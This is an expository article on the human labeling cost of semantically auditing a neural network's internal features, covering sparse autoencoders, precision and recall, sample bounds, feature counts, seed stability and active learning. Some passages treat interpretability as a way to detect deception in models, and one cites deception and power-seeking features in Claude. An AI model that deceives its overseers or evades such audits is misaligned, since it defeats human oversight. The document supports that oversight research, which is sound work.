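# How much human labeling effort it takes to audit what a neural network's internal features mean

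## What a semantic audit is and what its cost depends on

In a semantic audit of a neural network, an auditor gives each of the network's internal parts a short description of what it represents, such as "names of cities" or "sarcasm", and checks the description against how the part behaves. Semantic audits belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a model. Much of the interest in them comes from AI safety. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers thought to try, while an audit of the internals might reveal a tendency, such as deception, that no test had triggered.

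Checking descriptions takes human labour, and large models have a great many parts. How much labour depends first on what counts as a part.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a large arithmetic function arranged in layers of units called neurons. For any input, such as a sentence or a photograph, each neuron outputs a number called its activation. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, but an automatic optimisation process sets the weights that determine what each neuron responds to. Training does not produce a description of each neuron's role. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with an aeroplane, whose wings and wheels have known roles because engineers put them there for a purpose.

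Auditing a network one neuron at a time works badly because many neurons are polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and whose activation affects the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes as the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if each concept is only rarely active. Under this hypothesis, each concept lies along a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons.

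Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and the outputs of sparse autoencoders among the word's meanings. For an audit, a feature is any unit or direction inside the network whose activity people take to represent something.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the formulation of Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, it takes the list h of d activations at one layer and computes two things:

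z = f(Ah + a)  
ĥ = Bz + b

Here A and B are tables of weights, a and b are constants, and f is a simple nonlinear function. The list z has m entries, where m is usually far larger than d. Whoever trains the SAE chooses m, which is called the dictionary size. Training pushes ĥ towards h while keeping almost all of z at zero. In the SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 60 entries were non-zero at once. Each entry of z is one feature. Its value measures how strongly the feature is firing, and the matching column of B gives the feature's direction in the original network.

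Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries, but it doesn't produce descriptions of the features. Each feature is a direction, plus a record of the inputs on which it fires. A person or a language model normally adds the description afterwards by reading some of those inputs and guessing what they have in common.

Sharkey and colleagues treat such a guess as a hypothesis until someone has validated it. They cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators found dramatically different meanings in the same directions, depending on which dataset the example sentences came from. Even arbitrarily chosen directions tend to yield plausible descriptions. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may use concepts people have no words for, so some features may have no good description. It is unclear how often this happens. Meng and colleagues found that descriptions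 from Neuronpedia, an online collection of feature descriptions, varied so much in reliability that they had a language model filter them before use.

### A description as a classifier

A description of a feature must predict something to be testable. Paulo and colleagues treat the description as a binary classifier that should let a reader tell whether the feature fires on a given passage of text. The auditor can then compare the prediction with the recorded activation. Collecting activations takes little effort because running the network produces them. The judgement takes the most effort, since a person has to give a yes-or-no answer on whether the concept is present in each example.

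Two numbers measure how well the predictions match. Of the examples on which the feature fires, recall is the share that fit the description. Of the examples that fit the description, precision is the share on which the feature fires. The research group EleutherAI illustrates both with a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In an invented collection, "stop" occurs in 100 passages, following "don't" in 12 of them and "won't" in 8.

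| Description | Passages that fit | Fitting passages where the feature fires | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 12 | 12 | 60% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

The top description is too broad and the middle one too narrow. An auditor who measured only recall would accept the broad one, which is a common mistake. In the usual human test, raters see the inputs that activate a neuron most and judge whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show that this test measures only recall. In their example of a neuron that fires on pictures of pets, "animal" gets a perfect recall score even though the neuron is inactive for half the animals in the sample.

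Even careful human labelers write broad descriptions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses 722 features that domain experts had described by hand and finds only 235 distinct descriptions. "Plural nouns" alone covers 101 features. Some of these may be near-copies of one concept at different layers, and then sharing a description is harmless. But if the features fire on different plural nouns, the description has good recall and poor precision.

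The two scores also take different amounts of labeling effort. For recall, a computer can pull out the passages on which the feature fires, and a person reads a sample of them. For precision, somebody has to find passages that contain the concept, including those on which the feature does not fire. SAE features are so sparse that Paulo and colleagues put the activating examples below 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each feature, so a person reading passages at random would mostly record absences.

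Treating a feature as a classifier of inputs leaves out its effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation but follows no simple pattern in the inputs. Such a feature has to be described by its effect, and testing that description requires intervening on the model. Barez and colleagues go further and include causal relevance in their definition of a feature. Most existing descriptions are about inputs, however, so judgements about inputs are the natural unit for counting effort. This count underestimates the effort for anyone who also wants causal evidence.

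### Writing, testing and certifying

An auditor judges a sample of examples, which may be unrepresentative by chance. Learning theory handles this with two numbers. The tolerated error, ε, is how far a result may be from the truth, and the tolerated chance of failure, δ, is how likely the result may be to miss by more than ε. With both at 0.05, an auditor who measures a description's accuracy at 90% can say with at least 95% confidence that the true figure lies between 85% and 95%. When the task is to find a rule rather than to score one, ε limits the share of cases that the rule gets wrong. *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (Hu, Jayant and colleagues, 2026) uses ε and δ in this way for families of yes-or-no functions, with SAE features as one example.

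Testing a description that somebody has already written is the simplest task. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give error rates for several scores. For accuracy, their formula rearranges to

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where n is the number of randomly drawn examples. With ε and δ both at 0.05, n is 738. Halving ε quadruples that figure, while cutting δ tenfold raises it only to about 1,200, so precision of measurement costs much more than confidence does. Accuracy is a poor score for rare features, however, because a description that never predicts firing would be right almost every time. For recall and precision the same formula applies, but n counts only the relevant examples. Finding 738 passages on which the feature fires is easy. If a concept appears in one passage in 10,000, finding 738 passages that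 contain it by random reading would take more than seven million judgements. A method that chooses its examples well can save most of that.

Writing a description means searching among many candidates, and the labeling effort depends on whether the writer wants a guarantee. Yan and colleagues' theorem covers choosing the best-scoring concept from a fixed list, with δ divided by the length of the list. A list of 1,000 concepts raises the requirement from 738 examples to about 2,120. Each example needs an answer for every concept on the list, so people supplying those answers separately would make over two million judgements for one feature.

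Writing a description of a feature takes few examples if nobody has to guarantee that the description is right. Paulo and colleagues show their description-writing model just 40 activating passages per feature. Learning theory has a similar gap. *Activized Learning* (2011) defines label complexity as a number of judgements, or labels, sufficient to bring the expected error down to ε, and notes that learning a concept can take significantly fewer labels than verifying that one has learned it. In an audit, too, a good description may come quickly, but most of the effort goes into verifying it.

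Certifying a whole model is harder still, because all the descriptions have to be accurate at once. One safe method splits δ evenly across the features. With a million features, the requirement for each rises from 738 to about 3,500 judgements, for a total of about 3.5 billion. An auditor could instead check only a sample of features and settle for a weaker certificate, such as one stating that at least 95% of the descriptions are accurate.

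Neither certificate covers what the SAE fails to capture, even if the descriptions of all its features are true. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Full audits and targeted ones

Many people who worry about AI risk want to know whether a model represents concepts such as deceiving its user or building a weapon, rather than which feature tracks plural nouns. A targeted audit starts from the concepts they care about and looks for features that match. With ten concepts and twenty candidate features for each, the auditor has 200 features to test instead of millions.

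The saving from a targeted audit depends on the auditor having thought of the right concepts. Meng and colleagues make this point about "top-down" methods in general, which rely on human hypotheses about what to look for and do not explain every feature in a dictionary. Dreyer and colleagues sort the concepts in a model into valid, spurious and unexpected ones, and note that tests for predefined concepts leave the unexpected ones unstudied. Failing to find a concept is also weak evidence that the model lacks it, so a targeted audit can support the claim that a dangerous concept is present much better than the claim that none is. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general text had no good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did.

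### The accounting identity

Both kinds of audit have the same cost structure:

**effort = features × judgements per feature × repeats for error × time per judgement × share left to people**

The number of features depends on which dictionary the auditor chooses and whether the audit is full or targeted. The number of judgements per feature depends on ε, δ and how well the auditor picks examples. Judgements are repeated because people make mistakes. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) assume that each rater errs with a fixed probability η and collect several answers per image to compensate. The last factor is the fraction of judgements that people must make because language models cannot make them or the auditor does not trust them to.

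An audit of 10,000 features, with 738 judgements per feature and three people answering every question, requires about 22 million answers. At ten seconds per answer, which is purely an assumption, that takes about 61,500 hours, or some 31 years of full-time work for one person. If machines did 99% of the judging, 615 hours of human work would remain. Because the factors multiply, reducing any one of them a hundredfold reduces the total a hundredfold.

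Features that are hard to describe probably need more judgements, take longer to judge and more often have to be judged by people instead of machines. If so, multiplying the average of each factor gives too low a total. The identity also leaves out fixed costs such as training the SAE, recruiting raters and designing the experiments.

Each factor has its own literature, but no published work appears to combine active learning (the theory of choosing which examples to judge), annotator error and the measured cost of human labelling in one estimate for a network's internal features. Yan and colleagues offer the closest theoretical work. They treat describing a neuron as machine learning in reverse, a search for the concept that matches a given neuron, but they count only examples and not the labour of judging them. Oikarinen and colleagues measure rater error and monetary cost in their crowdsourcing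 study, but give no theory of how the number of judgements grows with the network. Hu and colleagues count bits of storage and data samples.

Other theoretical work addresses related problems. *XAudit* (2022) analyses how many queries an auditor needs when a model explains its answers, and finds that the number varies greatly with the type of explanation. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) proves that checking explanations of individual decisions can take an extremely large number of queries when the data have many dimensions. Both papers concern a model's outputs, not its internal features. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives near-optimal guarantees for active learning with neural networks, but there the network is the learner, not the object of an audit. An estimate of total human effort therefore has to combine separate results that rest on different assumptions,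 and nobody seems to have tested such an estimate against a complete audit.

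## How many features there are to describe

The first factor in the accounting identity is the number of features. For an auditor who settles for neurons, finding it is a matter of arithmetic. Most language models are transformers, which stack near-identical layers, and the units people usually mean by "neurons" sit in one block of each layer. In the classic design, that block has four neurons for every dimension of the layer's width (the length of the list of activations that one layer passes to the next). So

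neurons = 4 × layers × width

The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 has 12 layers of width 768. Each layer has four times as many neurons as its width, so the model has 36,864 neurons. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports that Pythia-12B, the largest in a family of open research models, has 36 layers of width 5,120. That makes about 737,000 neurons. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288 and about 4.7 million neurons. It has about 1,400 times as many weights as the small GPT-2 but only 128 times as many neurons, because the number of weights per layer grows with the square of the width, while the number of neurons grows in proportion to the width. An audit of neurons would therefore grow more slowly than the model. But neurons are often polysemantic, so auditors tend to work with SAE features instead, and no formula gives the number of those from a model's layers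 and width.

### The dictionaries that people have trained

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. The researchers counted a feature as dead if it never fired on a sample of ten million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By that test, about 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

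That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many features to describe. The often-quoted figure of 34 million overstates the work of an audit almost threefold. Some of the "dead" features may respond to things that appear less than once in ten million tokens, so 11.7 million is probably a slight undercount.

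OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4, also from 2024, had 16 million features. Open collections have fewer features per SAE but cover more of each model. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of five Google Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs at three sites, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features apiece, and four selected layers also have one with about a million. The 27-billion-parameter model has 62 layers, so one 256,000-feature SAE at every site gives about 49 million features. Many of these are probably near-copies of features at neighbouring layers.

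| Model | What is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | neurons, all layers | 36,864 |
| Pythia-12B | neurons, all layers | 737,280 |
| GPT-3 | neurons, all layers | 4.7 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | SAE features, one site, largest dictionary | about 1 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | SAE features, three sites in every layer | about 49 million |
| GPT-4 | SAE features, one dictionary | 16 million |
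| Claude 3 Sonnet | SAE features, one layer | 34 million, of which about 12 million live |

### Why a model has no natural number of features

The number of features an auditor of Gemma 3 has to describe can vary about sixtyfold, depending on which dictionary they download. On the download page for one of the models, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google lists four widths, from 16,000 to a million features, and generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. The recommendation is based on which dictionaries are convenient to use, not on how many concepts the model contains.

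Larger dictionaries add new features and also change some of those found in smaller ones. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann, Leask and colleagues (2024) found that larger SAEs learn some features similar to those in smaller SAEs and others that are entirely new. Some of the similar ones come from feature splitting, in which a broad feature such as "mathematics" may split into narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry". A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature fires in place of a broad one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words starting with S may fail to fire on "short" because a feature for the word "short" fires instead.

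Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, show why the usual training methods encourage both. Suppose the activations for a passage on algebra contain a general mathematics component of strength 3 and, at right angles to it, an algebra component of strength 4. An SAE could represent them with two features, at activations 3 and 4, or with a single feature pointing along their sum, at activation √(3² + 4²) = 5. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well. Many SAEs incur a penalty proportional to total activation, which is 7 for the pair and 5 for the single feature. Others allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once, and the single feature takes up one place instead of two. Under either rule, training favours the single, narrower feature, and the general mathematics feature does not activate on algebra.

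Splitting gives the auditor more features to describe, although the narrow ones may be easier to describe well. Absorption is worse for accuracy. The description "words starting with S" would keep its perfect recall but lose some precision, and an auditor would notice only by checking S-words on which the feature doesn't fire. Jin and colleagues propose an extra penalty for spreading one concept over several similar features, and they report that it reduces splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction. If that holds for dictionaries with many millions of features, auditors could have fewer features to describe without losing any concepts.

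Counting rare concepts raises the estimate. Templeton and colleagues report that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally has to be before the concept gets its own feature. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah noted that a dictionary with 13 million resolved features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but that Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guessed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times more features, or upwards of 1.3 billion. Google DeepMind (2024) likewise wrote that a language model can probably detect "millions or even billions" of features.

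The coffee-shop argument is suggestive, but it assumes that a model has a separate feature for each thing it knows about. A model might instead represent a particular café by combining features for the neighbourhood, for cafés and for the words in the name. Its knowledge could then grow a hundredfold while its number of features grew far less. Olah offered the idea as an informal note, and added that features below some level of rarity may be effectively impossible to resolve without much more efficient methods. An auditor can't describe features that no dictionary contains, so this uncertainty affects how much of the model an audit can cover more than how much labeling it takes.

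Counting features is harder still if some of them aren't single directions. The same set of notes discusses concepts that might vary continuously, with "midnight on Tuesday" lying between the directions for Tuesday and Wednesday. Every direction in between would then have its own meaning, and an SAE would have to divide the continuum into a finite number of pieces. The number of pieces would depend at least as much on the SAE as on the model.

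### Whether a second training run gives the same features

The features an SAE learns depend heavily on the random seed, the number that sets its weights at the start of training. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to make the pairs as similar as possible, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Each feature has two sets of weights, one for detecting it and one for writing it back into the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared only if pairing by each set gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

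The two runs shared only 30% of their features for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a dictionary of 131,000 features. They shared 42% for a small Pythia model with 32,000 features, though an earlier write-up by EleutherAI reported 53%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. Many of the features that had no match in the other run still had good descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

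With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in no other run. The nine dictionaries together would then contain about 3.2 dictionaries' worth of features that occur only once, plus at least 0.65 of a dictionary of shared features. Nine runs on one small model therefore give nearly four times as many distinct features as a single run. Paulo and Belrose's curve suggests that the share of features found in only one run would never fall to zero, however many seeds were added.

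In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features reappeared more often. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%, and the rest fell in between. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The 75% is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, although the matching rule here was looser, and the models, sites and dictionary sizes also differed.

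When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%. The type of SAE made more difference. An older design, which penalises total activation, had only 0.3% unstable features, but it captured 83% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 89% for the main design.

Unstable features seem to contribute less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable features in one test and four times as many unstable ones in another, to make up for the unstable ones firing less often. Removing the stable features damaged the predictions far more. Most unstable features responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. They also lay in a region of the activation space that was much the same from run to run. To see how the features could change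 while the region did not, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but divided it into different directions on each run, so the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

Given this, an auditor might describe only the stable half of a dictionary. That seems reasonable for GPT-2, but it is riskier in an audit for dangerous behaviour, because a feature that fires once in a million passages barely affects average performance, however much it matters when it fires. Finding the stable features requires training several SAEs, which takes computation but not human labour. The stability test also caught a failure that the description scores missed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned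 nothing, machine-written descriptions of the features could still score well, but almost none of the features were stable.

Seeds are only one source of variation. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data, using three language models and four types of SAE. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, and counted features as shared under the same strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used. These are the results for two types of SAE on the model Gemma 2 2B:

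| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK SAE | Shared with the reference, ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs already reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference did. So two SAEs can score equally well on the usual quality measure and still have mostly different features. In one moderately similar pair of matched features from the ReLU SAEs, the description of the smaller run's feature was about medical topics, while the other was about mathematical expressions and code. An auditor who retrains an SAE therefore can't just reuse the old descriptions. The stable features might keep theirs, but someone would first have to find out which features are stable.

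Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for dictionaries of tens of millions of features. EleutherAI stopped at 131,000 features because the pairing already took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory, and its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. Gerasimov and colleagues look up each feature's nearest neighbour instead, which takes much less compute, so the obstacle may now be the compute needed to train several very large SAEs.

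### How the count grows with compute and model size

Templeton and colleagues also studied how best to divide a given amount of compute between the number of features in an SAE and the number of training steps. They used the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty for feature activity, as a rough measure of quality. The best number of features and the best number of steps each grew roughly as a power of the compute, with features growing somewhat faster. Compute is proportional to features times steps, so the two exponents must add up to one, and the exponent for features must be a little over one half. With a hundred times the compute, the best SAE therefore has somewhat more than ten times as many features.

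An SAE's developer can use this rule to decide what is worth training for one model. The rule doesn't estimate how many concepts the model has or account for dead features, whose share rose steeply in the larger dictionaries.

There is less evidence on how the number of features varies with model size. OpenAI researchers found in 2024 that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same reconstruction error. An experiment by Sawmya and colleagues might seem to conflict with that finding. They trained a 512-feature SAE on Pythia-12B's activations for exam questions, mapped the activations of nine smaller Pythia models into the same space, and counted how many of the SAE's concepts became active. Models below 200 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of them. The 410-million-parameter model activated about 95%, which left little room for larger models to activate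 more.

A dictionary of 512 features is too small to show whether models stop acquiring features at 410 million parameters. In a trial run at that size, only 211 features ever fired. The dictionary's concepts were broad, such as applications of Newton's laws or types of warranty, and a small model can have those too. Larger models presumably add rarer and more specific features, which a dictionary this small has no room for.

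Dictionary sizes have not closely followed model size. McDougall and colleagues offer the same four SAE widths for the 270-million-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. With a 256,000-feature SAE at every site, the small model has about 14 million features and the large one about 49 million. The large model has more only because it has more layers. Published counts seem to reflect the budgets and habits of the people who train SAEs at least as much as the models themselves. A forecast of audit effort has to assume some rate of growth in the number of features, and these results are consistent with a wide range of rates.

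### How long a complete account would be

Instead of counting features, one could try to estimate how much text a complete account of a network would fill. Two participants in an online discussion of interpretability argued about this. The first held that a full explanation of a network's behaviour probably can't be much shorter than the network itself. A 10-terabyte model would then need a manual of around 10 terabytes, or about ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Human concepts might shorten it a hundredfold, to 100,000 such books, because a short phrase can call up a lot that the reader already knows. Or perhaps a system would produce the relevant pages on request, and nobody would write out the whole manual.

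The second participant accepted the estimate but questioned whether it mattered, arguing that AIs could do most of the work and that the accuracy required depends on the use. An audit for deception might only require detecting when the circuits for deception are active, which could mean explaining 0.0001% of the network. Interpretability methods that stay reliable when developers train a model against them might require understanding nearly all of it. The first participant thought that leaving the work to AIs was plausible, and probably necessary for the most ambitious projects, but maintained that a "sparse" or "short" description can still be enormous.

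The estimate of 10 terabytes is a sound rough guide to the size of a *full* explanation. A far shorter text that determined everything the network does would be a drastically compressed version of the network. Engineers compress networks, for instance by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, but that makes them only four times smaller, not thousands of times. The hundredfold saving from human concepts is a guess, and some of it would come from leaving out detail, as broad descriptions like "plural nouns" do.

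A semantic audit, however, requires much less than a full explanation. Ten-word descriptions of 12 million features come to about 120 million words, or 0.7 gigabytes, which is less than a ten-thousandth of 10 terabytes. At 250 words a minute, one person could read them in about four years of full-time work, compared with some 700 years for the 100,000 books. The descriptions are so much shorter because they leave out how the network computes each feature and how the features combine to produce an answer. The argument from description length therefore doesn't rule out a semantic audit, but it does show that a finished one would still leave most of the network unexplained.

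Giving the work to AIs reduces the last factor in the identity, the share left to people, but does not shorten the manual. It also raises the problem of how anyone would check a text too long to read.

The figure of 0.0001% was an illustration, not a measurement. Applied to the live features of Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, it comes to about 12, few enough for a small team to study closely, but the team would first have to know which 12. Templeton and colleagues did find features related to deception and power-seeking, but they warned that knowing about lies differs from being capable of lying, and both differ from actually lying. A feature that fires when the model reads a novel about a swindler may not fire when the model misleads its user. An auditor who claims that a dozen features cover all of a model's deception needs evidence that the other 12 million play no part in it, and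 some of that evidence has to come from examining them.

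## How choosing the examples cuts the judgements each feature needs

The second factor in the accounting identity is the number of judgements per feature. The figures so far, such as 738 judgements to measure a description's accuracy to within five percentage points, assume that the auditor draws examples at random. In active learning, the auditor chooses each example based on earlier answers and can often use far fewer judgements. The results in this section assume that annotators never make mistakes.

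Computer scientists developed the theory of active learning to train classifiers with fewer human labels. Hanneke (2014) gives the example of sorting web pages into news and other pages in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*. A program can collect millions of pages quickly, but a person has to read each one to label it. An audit has the same imbalance, so the auditor looks for a rule that predicts the person's judgement from something a computer can measure, such as the feature's activation. With an accurate rule, the auditor can extend a few judgements to the whole collection.

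### The cost of judging random texts

In passive learning, the auditor learns from random examples. She starts with a set of candidate rules and assumes that one of them is perfect. The number of judgements needed depends on how rich the set is, which theorists measure by its VC dimension, d, the largest number of texts that the rules can sort into "yes" and "no" in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "yes if the activation is at least z" can give either answer for a single text. With two texts, however, no such rule gives "yes" for the weaker activation and "no" for the stronger one, so d is 1.

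Suppose a person judges m random texts and the auditor keeps the rules that match every answer. A rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of texts survives with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There may be infinitely many bad rules, but a set with VC dimension d behaves roughly as if it held (1/ε)^d of them. To discard them all with probability 1 − δ, the auditor needs about

m ≈ (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

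judgements, up to a constant factor. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2015), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, give this as the known upper limit for passive learning. A more elaborate method, which takes a majority vote among rules fitted to different subsets of the answers, removes the factor log(1/ε), as Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, reports. No passive method can improve on (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the worst case. Halving the error therefore doubles the number of random judgements, however clever the analysis.

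The number of judgements needed here grows only as 1/ε because we assume that a perfect rule exists, so one wrong answer is enough to discard a rule. The number needed to measure a description's accuracy grows faster, as 1/ε², because an auditor who wants to know whether a description is right 90% or 91% of the time has to count many successes and failures.

### The CAL algorithm

Many random judgements are wasted because the auditor could have deduced the answer from earlier ones. The CAL algorithm, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994, skips them. It works as follows:

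1. Start with all the candidate rules.
2. Take a text at random from the collection.
3. Compare the answers that the surviving rules give for it. If they all agree, skip the text. The perfect rule is among them, so their shared answer must be right.
4. If any two of them disagree, ask a person, and discard every rule that gave the wrong answer.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the survivors disagree on so few texts that any of them is accurate enough.

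CAL never discards the perfect rule, since that rule never gives a wrong answer. Hanneke points out that after CAL has gone through m texts, the rules left are exactly those that would be left if a person had judged all m, even though CAL skips some. The computer must still process as many texts as in passive learning, but the person reads only some of them.

CAL requests a judgement on any text whose answer it can't deduce, without looking for the most informative text. Theorists call such methods "mellow", and *Activized Learning* describes this as the least one can expect from a reasonable active learner. More aggressive methods sometimes need fewer judgements, but CAL works with any set of rules and is easier to analyse.

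### The disagreement coefficient

How much CAL saves depends on how quickly the survivors come to agree. Three definitions make this precise. For any set of rules V, the region of disagreement DIS(V) is the set of texts on which at least two rules in V give different answers. P(DIS(V)) is that region's share of the collection. If h\* is the perfect rule, the ball B(h\*, r) contains every candidate rule that differs from h\* on at most a share r of the texts. The disagreement coefficient is then

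θ = sup over r > ε of P(DIS(B(h\*, r))) / r

where "sup" means the largest value that the ratio reaches or approaches. The coefficient compares the errors of individual rules with the amount of disagreement among them. If every survivor is wrong on at most 1% of texts and θ is 2, the survivors disagree on at most 2% of texts, and CAL can skip the other 98%.

*Rates of convergence in active learning* (Hanneke, 2011) shows that θ is 2 for rules with a single cutoff. When the texts are ordered by activation, a rule that differs from the perfect one on at most a share r of the texts has its cutoff within r of the true one. Together, these rules disagree on the texts within r of the true cutoff on either side, a share of 2r in all.

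At the other extreme, θ can be as large as the number of rules. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*, describe a set in which each rival rule differs from the perfect one on a single text of its own. With 10,000 such rivals and equally common texts, each rival is wrong on only one text in 10,000. Yet almost every text has a rival that gets it wrong, and each answer discards at most one rival.

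### How each batch of judgements halves the disagreement

The link between θ and the number of judgements is easiest to derive for a version of CAL that collects judgements in batches. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz analyse such a version, and *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes a similar one.

Suppose the surviving rules disagree on a share Δ of the texts. One of them is the perfect rule, so a surviving rule can be wrong only on the texts where they disagree. If its overall error is more than Δ/(2θ), it must be wrong on more than a share 1/(2θ) of those texts.

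The auditor now has a person judge a batch of random texts from the region. Inside the region this is ordinary passive learning, but the target error is only 1/(2θ), which is usually much larger than ε. Putting 1/(2θ) in place of ε in the passive formula gives a batch of about

θ (d log θ + log(1/δ′))

judgements, where δ′ is the tolerated chance that the batch fails. A successful batch leaves only rules that differ from the perfect one on at most Δ/(2θ) of the texts. By the definition of θ, these rules disagree on at most θ × Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2 of the texts, so the region has halved. (The definition covers only r above ε, but once Δ/(2θ) falls to ε, every survivor is already accurate enough.)

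The region starts out as at most the whole collection, so after log₂(1/ε) halvings it covers at most a share ε. Splitting δ evenly across the batches gives a total of about

θ · (d log θ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) · log(1/ε)

judgements. The exact theorem, in an appendix to *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, has log(eθ) instead of log θ, so that the term in d does not vanish when θ is 1.

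Ignoring the smaller logarithms, CAL needs about θd judgements each time it halves the error. If θ stays fixed, cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% roughly doubles the number of judgements CAL needs, but multiplies the number needed with randomly chosen examples by at least a hundred. Wiener and colleagues also prove a converse. In the usual case, where the number of judgements needed with random examples grows at least as fast as 1/ε, CAL achieves this kind of saving only if θ grows no faster than some power of log(1/ε).

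### Finding where a description starts to hold

Suppose an auditor is checking a feature described as "sarcasm". The texts that activate it most strongly are sarcastic, but some that activate it most weakly are only exaggerated. The auditor sorts all the texts that activate the feature from weakest to strongest activation, to find the point above which the description holds. The tolerated error ε is 0.01, so the estimated cutoff may be off by at most 1% of these texts.

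With random texts, the auditor could put the cutoff at the weakest text that a person called sarcastic. This is accurate enough if at least one judged text falls in the 1% of texts just above the true cutoff. The probability that none of m random texts falls in that 1% is 0.99^m, which drops below 5% at m = 299.

Binary search needs only seven judgements. The auditor first asks about the text in the middle of the line. If it is sarcastic, the cutoff lies in the weaker half, so the next question is about the middle of that half. Each answer halves the stretch that could contain the cutoff, and seven answers narrow it to 1/128 of the texts, or about 0.8%.

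CAL picks its texts at random instead of aiming for the middle, so it needs a few more judgements. It asks about a text only if that text lies closer to the cutoff than any earlier text on the same side. The chance of this is about 2/i for the i-th text, so questions soon become rare. If the cutoff is halfway along the line, CAL asks about 11 of the first 300 texts on average. It ends with the same cutoff as an auditor who had all 300 judged, because only the weakest "yes" and the strongest "no" determine the cutoff.

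| Tolerated error | Random judgements (95% confidence) | CAL, on average | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 7 | 4 |
| 1% | 299 | 11 | 7 |
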